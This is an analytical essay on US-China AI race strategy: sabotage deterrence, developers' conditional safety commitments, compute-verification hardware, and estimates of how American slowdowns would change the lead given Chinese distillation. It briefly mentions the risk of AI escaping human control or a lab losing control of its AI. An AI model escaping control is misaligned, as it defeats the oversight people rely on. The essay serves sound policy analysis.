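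Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to divert money from research to protection, and would reveal its intentions in the process. Their reply supports the more modest claim that sabotage would slow a determined rival.

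Rehman's group also fears that a state would attack too early because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger. They are right that a frightened state might attack without a doctrine of sabotage, but treating sabotage as legitimate self-defence could make an attack on a false alarm more likely. Because several states could carry out such an attack, the unilateralist's curse applies, and whether one happens depends on the most alarmed government.

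David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anybody could react, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. They also think automated research could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when China and the United States are only months apart. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, neither government has much reason to risk a war over the other's data centres.

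Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons they could use to answer an attack. Sabotage by hackers is less likely than an air strike to start a war, but the damage is easier to repair. The threat of such attacks might help China or Russia restrain an American developer, but few other states could make it believable.

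### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading American developers have written similar reasoning into their safety policies. Anthropic used to promise in its policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

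This is close to the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. The new policy is more believable than the old one in a close race, because a company under pressure is more likely to keep a promise that requires less sacrifice. But it offers the least protection when several companies are level, which is when, in the model, they take the most risks. With OpenAI close behind, the condition for a pause may rarely be met.

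Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the provision may change.

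There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If anybody can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a refusal by ChatGPT protects fewer people and may mostly inconvenience defenders. But if every company has a similar clause, one careless release would allow all the others to relax their safeguards, and each relaxation could justify another. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to what the least careful company does.

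OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's. Anybody can see that a rival has released a model, and testers can try to get around its safeguards. A rival's position is harder to know, because it may have a better model that it hasn't released. Neither policy gives the company that wrote it a way to find out what rivals are training.

Developers sometimes hold back without waiting for their rivals, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some of their training in 2026. A company has a selfish reason to stop an experiment that could harm its own business, just as nobody in Grace's game builds when disaster is certain.

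### What it would take to check

A developer that promises to hold back only if others do has to know whether they are doing so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into setting a rule, enforcing it and verifying compliance. The proposed rule would cap the number of calculations used to train a model. Chips could enforce it by stopping at the limit, and inspectors would verify compliance by checking chip records and supply chains. One of the co-authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

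Inspectors would have to see enough to detect cheating without learning military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that identifies this conflict as the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be manageable for superintelligence, because such a project would need huge data centres and look different from civilian AI. That is less plausible now than in 2024, because the models closest to automating AI research in 2026 are commercial products, and their developers train them on the same kinds of chips they use to serve ordinary customers.

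Inspection could also create the problem that Armstrong and colleagues found with information about rivals' capabilities. Confirming that a rival is keeping its promise lets a developer be more careful, but the same inspection may reveal that the rival has almost caught up, which is a reason to be less careful. A good inspection would therefore confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible about what a model can do.

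Belfield describes a partial check for undeclared training, in which an inspector sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared training, but the inspector learns nothing about the work. If a cheater secretly used 1 per cent of its registered chips, 300 random checks would find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The checks would miss unregistered chips, such as smuggled ones or secret output from a Chinese factory.

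*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by how soon engineers could make them work. Those that already work are mostly for finding and monitoring large sites. Cloud companies' billing records show who used which chips and for how long. Electricity use shows when a data centre is busy, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared one by its heat. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power and network use, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. It also can't tell permitted training from forbidden training, which a treaty inspector would need to do.

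A meter built into the chip would be much more useful. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits would each hold an allowance of calculations and block the chip when the allowance ran out. Ansari reports that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. In another design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. The H100 already counts its own calculations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's software could interfere with them.

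Nobody has a working prototype of a meter secure enough for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chipmakers started now, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Beijing would also have to agree to put them in Chinese-made chips.

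A cap on calculations would also need regular revision. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that exceeds the cap today could be trained with 300 to 4,000 times less compute by the time the meters were widespread. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the cap whenever tests show developers can get the same ability from less compute. As the cap fell, it would cover more companies and smaller data centres, and inspectors would have more places to check.

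Ansari argues that hardware only has to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, not prevent it. That standard would suit a stag hunt, in which each country wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does. It would be less useful against a government that believed it was in a prisoner's dilemma and thought it could finish its model before anyone responded to the broken seal.

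## What would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, he wrote in a passage that Qian quotes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", meaning projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

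Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But in November he wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If China kept going at full speed, democracies couldn't gain that much time without giving up their lead.

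The AI company employees who signed the July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also doubted that anyone could slow down alone. The letter says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger TheZvi. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

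Amodei has a large stake in how a slowdown would work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that when Amodei proposed to pace the AI race, his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law that slowed every American developer could help Anthropic keep its position, and the chip controls Amodei supports would hold back its Chinese competitors. But a slowdown would also reduce Anthropic's revenue.

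### What China could do on its own

Amodei's limit assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. MTS Live's newsletter article *America First* points out that some people who fear China will overtake America also say that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If they do, slowing American development might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The article describes this as speculation.

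On 3 December ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't fast-follow. Most of the difference comes from the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation is worth about 6.5 months to China, so ChinaTalk's result depends on the accuracy of that estimate. ChinaTalk doesn't sell models or chips, but the Institute wants tighter rules on chips and distillation, and a high estimate of copying supports its case.

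If ChinaTalk is right, Amodei's limit is too strict. Chinese developers can learn from American models only while those models are better than their own. To overtake, they would have to reach a new level of ability first, using their own resources. Suppose American developers were due to reach some level in January 2028. On ChinaTalk's lower figure, Chinese developers working alone would reach it in February 2029. The Americans could therefore be almost 13 months late and still get there first, even though the measured gap today is half that.

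Thirteen months is probably too high, because Chinese developers would keep the data and methods they have already copied and could go on learning from American models already on sale. The most America could slow down without losing its lead is more likely between six and 13 months.

### Limiting compute

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts the inputs used to build new models, for example by limiting developers' compute or their use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that America would then lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

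Halving the leading American laboratories' compute would reduce their compute advantage over Chinese laboratories from sixteenfold to eightfold. At the Institute for Progress's rate, this would shorten their lead by 3.25 months. If distillation moves China forward by 6.5 months regardless of what the Americans do, the measured gap would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25.

But weaker American models would also give Chinese developers less to copy. The Institute estimates that distillation recovers half of the 13-month lead that American compute should provide. If it always recovers half, the gap would fall only to about 4.9 months. This assumption matters more with deeper cuts. Reducing American compute to a quarter would erase the gap if distillation still recovered 6.5 months, but would leave a gap of 3.25 months if it recovered half.

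A limit could also be a fixed amount of compute instead of a share of what developers would otherwise have. If the leaders' compute would have doubled every nine months, freezing it would set them back another 3.25 months every nine months. After a year and a half, they would have a quarter of the compute they had expected. A freeze that seems mild at first could therefore eliminate the lead, unless China's compute stopped growing too.

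Tighter chip controls could make up for part of the lead American developers would lose by slowing down. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that China rents nearly a quarter of its compute abroad and gets another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing all the rented compute would put China about 1.3 months further behind. Losing the smuggled chips as well would raise that to 2.8 months, almost enough to offset a halving of American compute. The effect will be smaller for now, because the November rule lets Chinese companies rent small amounts of compute, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

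UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. The company is still running smaller experiments, so it expects to make up some of the lost time.

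Six weeks is less than a quarter of the American lead over China, but Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training was due to start or when it will start. It concedes that Anthropic's October share prospectus also reported a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders can't measure how much it slows Anthropic down.

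### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American laboratories keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it.

If American laboratories held each finished model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese developers who learn nothing from American models would still match it 6.5 months after it is finished, or two weeks after its release. If each month of delay sets them back a month, they would match it 12.5 months after it is finished. In an intermediate case, distillation recovers half the distance between what they could build alone and the best model they can query. Working alone, they would trail by 13 months. The best model they could query would be six months older, so it would be only seven months ahead of what they could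 build alone. Distillation would recover 3.5 of those months, leaving them 9.5 months behind.

In the last case, the American lead in finished models grows by three months, but the lead in models that customers can use shrinks from 6.5 months to 3.5. Benchmarks of public models would therefore show China catching up, even though it had fallen further behind in finished models.

The table gives the gap between finished American and Chinese models, in months, for both kinds of slowdown:

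| American action | Copying recovers half the distance | Copying is worth 6.5 months, minus any release delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Halve compute | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Cut compute to a quarter | 3.3 | 0 |
| Delay releases by six months | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Halve compute and delay releases | 7.9 | 9.3 |

Under these assumptions, America could halve its leading laboratories' compute and still increase its lead if it also delayed releases. ChinaTalk likewise suggests combining the two measures.

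The benefit of a delay would be small for the first few months, because Chinese developers could still copy existing American models that were better than their own. The delay would also have to cover every leading American developer, because a Chinese company without access to Mythos Preview could have copied GPT-5.5 instead.

Delaying a release also doesn't slow the development of the most advanced models, so ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. A delay might satisfy someone worried about hackers, but it does very little for someone worried that a laboratory will lose control of its own AI.

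ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose revenue if they slowed down, though not necessarily to Chinese ones, and lower revenue could leave them with fewer chips later. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches.

### What could make these estimates wrong

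It is uncertain how many months of lead a given compute advantage provides. Astral Codex Ten treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the higher rate, halving American compute would set the US back by more than the entire measured gap.

The uncertainty matters much less for ordinary safety rules, such as those on testing and disclosure. Astral Codex Ten estimates that these would cost American companies perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If the companies lost 2 per cent of their compute, their lead would shrink by about three days at the Institute's rate and six days at the higher one. The article argues for such rules, but the conclusion would hold even if its cost estimate were several times too low.

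China's compute could also grow faster than expected. Nvidia's H200 chips are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let companies import them if it saw a chance to catch up. Doubling Chinese laboratories' compute would narrow the gap by 3.25 months, as would halving American laboratories' compute. Doing both would reduce the American compute advantage from sixteenfold to fourfold. Domestic production is unlikely to double China's compute soon. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. An American slowdown would therefore be safer in 2027 than in the 2030s, when China may make its own chips in large numbers.

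Theft is a particular danger in the second scenario. If a company delays a model's release by six months, thieves have six more months to steal its weights before any paying customer can use it. Anthropic said it postponed its training run partly to protect the new model's weights.

### Forecasts of a longer or shorter lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls, stops distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, which Anthropic says could secure a 12-to-24-month lead. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese developers reach the frontier or even overtake American developers.

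The lower end of that range is consistent with the Institute for Progress's rate. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China. At that rate, an elevenfold advantage implies a lead of about 11 months if China copies nothing. A 24-month lead would need an advantage of roughly 170 times, more than even the widest estimate of the gap between the two countries' chip production. It would therefore require another source of advantage, which Anthropic expects to come from AI that helps build better AI.

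It is too early to judge the forecast. The US government and American laboratories have since done some of what Anthropic wanted, through the November chip rule and the defences against distillation, but the gap was still six to seven months at the end of November. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, so its claim that they would work deserves some caution.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast that China would trail by three to six months through 2028. So far the gap has been slightly longer. The project had assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026, but there is no public sign that it has. China also seems to have a smaller share of the world's AI chips than the project assumed. The project said that less pooling would mean a larger American lead, so the longer gap fits its reasoning.

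The forecast's most important claims are still untested. The AI Futures Project expected the decisive period of AI progress to come in 2027 and 2028, and expected China to steal algorithms and finished models along the way. No theft of a leading model's weights is publicly known. The project's members worry most about AI that escapes human control and would prefer that both countries stop racing. They still recommend strict chip controls to anyone who cares mainly about the race, because they think enforcement could determine whether America's lead disappears by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035.

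### Whether automated research makes a lead grow

Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. When AI models do much of the research, their developer can also use its compute to run more AI researchers. A lead in chips would then become a growing lead in algorithms, and giving up compute would set a developer back further than the Institute's rate suggests.

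Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly used to build its successors. There is little independent evidence for this. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but that Epoch AI's results showed no recent acceleration as of August. They add that even full automation might only keep progress at its current speed if compute for experiments runs short or new ideas become harder to find.

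Faster progress also wouldn't necessarily lengthen the gap in months. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed for a developer once its models reach a certain level of ability. The Americans get there 6.5 months before the Chinese, and by the time the Chinese arrive, the Americans are ahead by what would be 13 months of progress at today's speed. From then on both move twice as fast, so China is still 6.5 months behind, but the difference between the two countries' models is twice as large. The gap in months grows only if automation speeds up American laboratories more than Chinese ones. The Americans' larger supply of chips makes that likely, though nobody knows how much bigger their speed-up would be.

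A limit on automated research in America alone could reverse this. In the same example, American developers would continue at today's speed, while Chinese developers would double theirs 6.5 months after the Americans could have. The Chinese developers would then close the gap by a month every month and catch up after another 6.5 months. Because they have far fewer chips, they might get a smaller speed-up and take longer. A strict American limit would therefore be safe for about a year, by which time the United States would need either an agreement with China or a way to stop Chinese developers from automating their research.

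Amodei's milder proposal is for Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Researchers could still use the previous, slightly older model during the wait, so the rule would delay each new model by the full two or three months only if AI did nearly all the research.

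### How large a lead is large enough

Some people in Washington want a larger lead before American developers slow down. Qian asked how large it should be, and none of those she asked had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", in which case the time to slow down would never come. Some ways to enlarge the lead also conflict with the purpose of slowing down. One is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to limit.

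Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. When benchmarks show that America is ahead, people turn to other supposed Chinese advantages, such as talent, electricity, data or the popularity of open-weight models. She argues that these are often exaggerated or have little to do with the frontier. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries pretrain on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

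Qian's argument favours people who want regulation, but she is right that a condition nobody defines can serve as a permanent excuse. Still, if automated research could let China close a six-month gap within a year, a government might reasonably want a bigger lead before it restricts such research at home. It could meet Qian's objection by announcing in advance what lead would be enough and how it would measure that lead.

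In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what America is supposed to be leading in. He agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination. He also asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China could see a reason for sabotage in a lead that Washington regards as breathing room.

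### The case against slowing alone

David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, argues against slowing down because the American lead is so short that "every month counts". His argument doesn't address the evidence that China depends on American models. A better argument starts from how weak that evidence is.

Nobody has seen what Chinese developers do when American models stop improving. The estimate of 6.5 months comes largely from one company's experiments with much smaller models. If Chinese developers depended less on American models than expected, the United States might notice late, because Chinese laboratories could keep their best models private and outside testers need time to evaluate the ones they release. Restarting would also take time, because a large pretraining run can last months. If it took three months to discover the mistake and another three to train a new model, nearly all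 of today's lead would be gone.

A smaller lead could also make AI less safe. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides abandon caution. Anthropic makes the same argument. If American developers slowed down to be careful and a Chinese rival caught up, they might rush through the most dangerous stage of development and lose the time the slowdown was meant to provide.

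This is a strong argument against deep cuts in American compute or a long ban on automated research. It is a much weaker argument against testing rules that add a few days, or against release delays, since American laboratories would still have their best models. A government could slow development in steps and stop slowing it if China's models improved faster than expected, but it would need better information about unreleased Chinese models than anyone has published.

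The first direct evidence is recent. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, while its larger GLM-5.5 remained late. If Chinese laboratories keep falling behind schedule as American models become harder to copy, it will seem less plausible that they would overtake American developers during a slowdown, unless the November chip rule explains the delays.

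Even if China depends on American models, a single American company can't use that dependence to slow China down. If Anthropic waits until January to train its next model, Chinese developers can still learn from OpenAI's and Google's.
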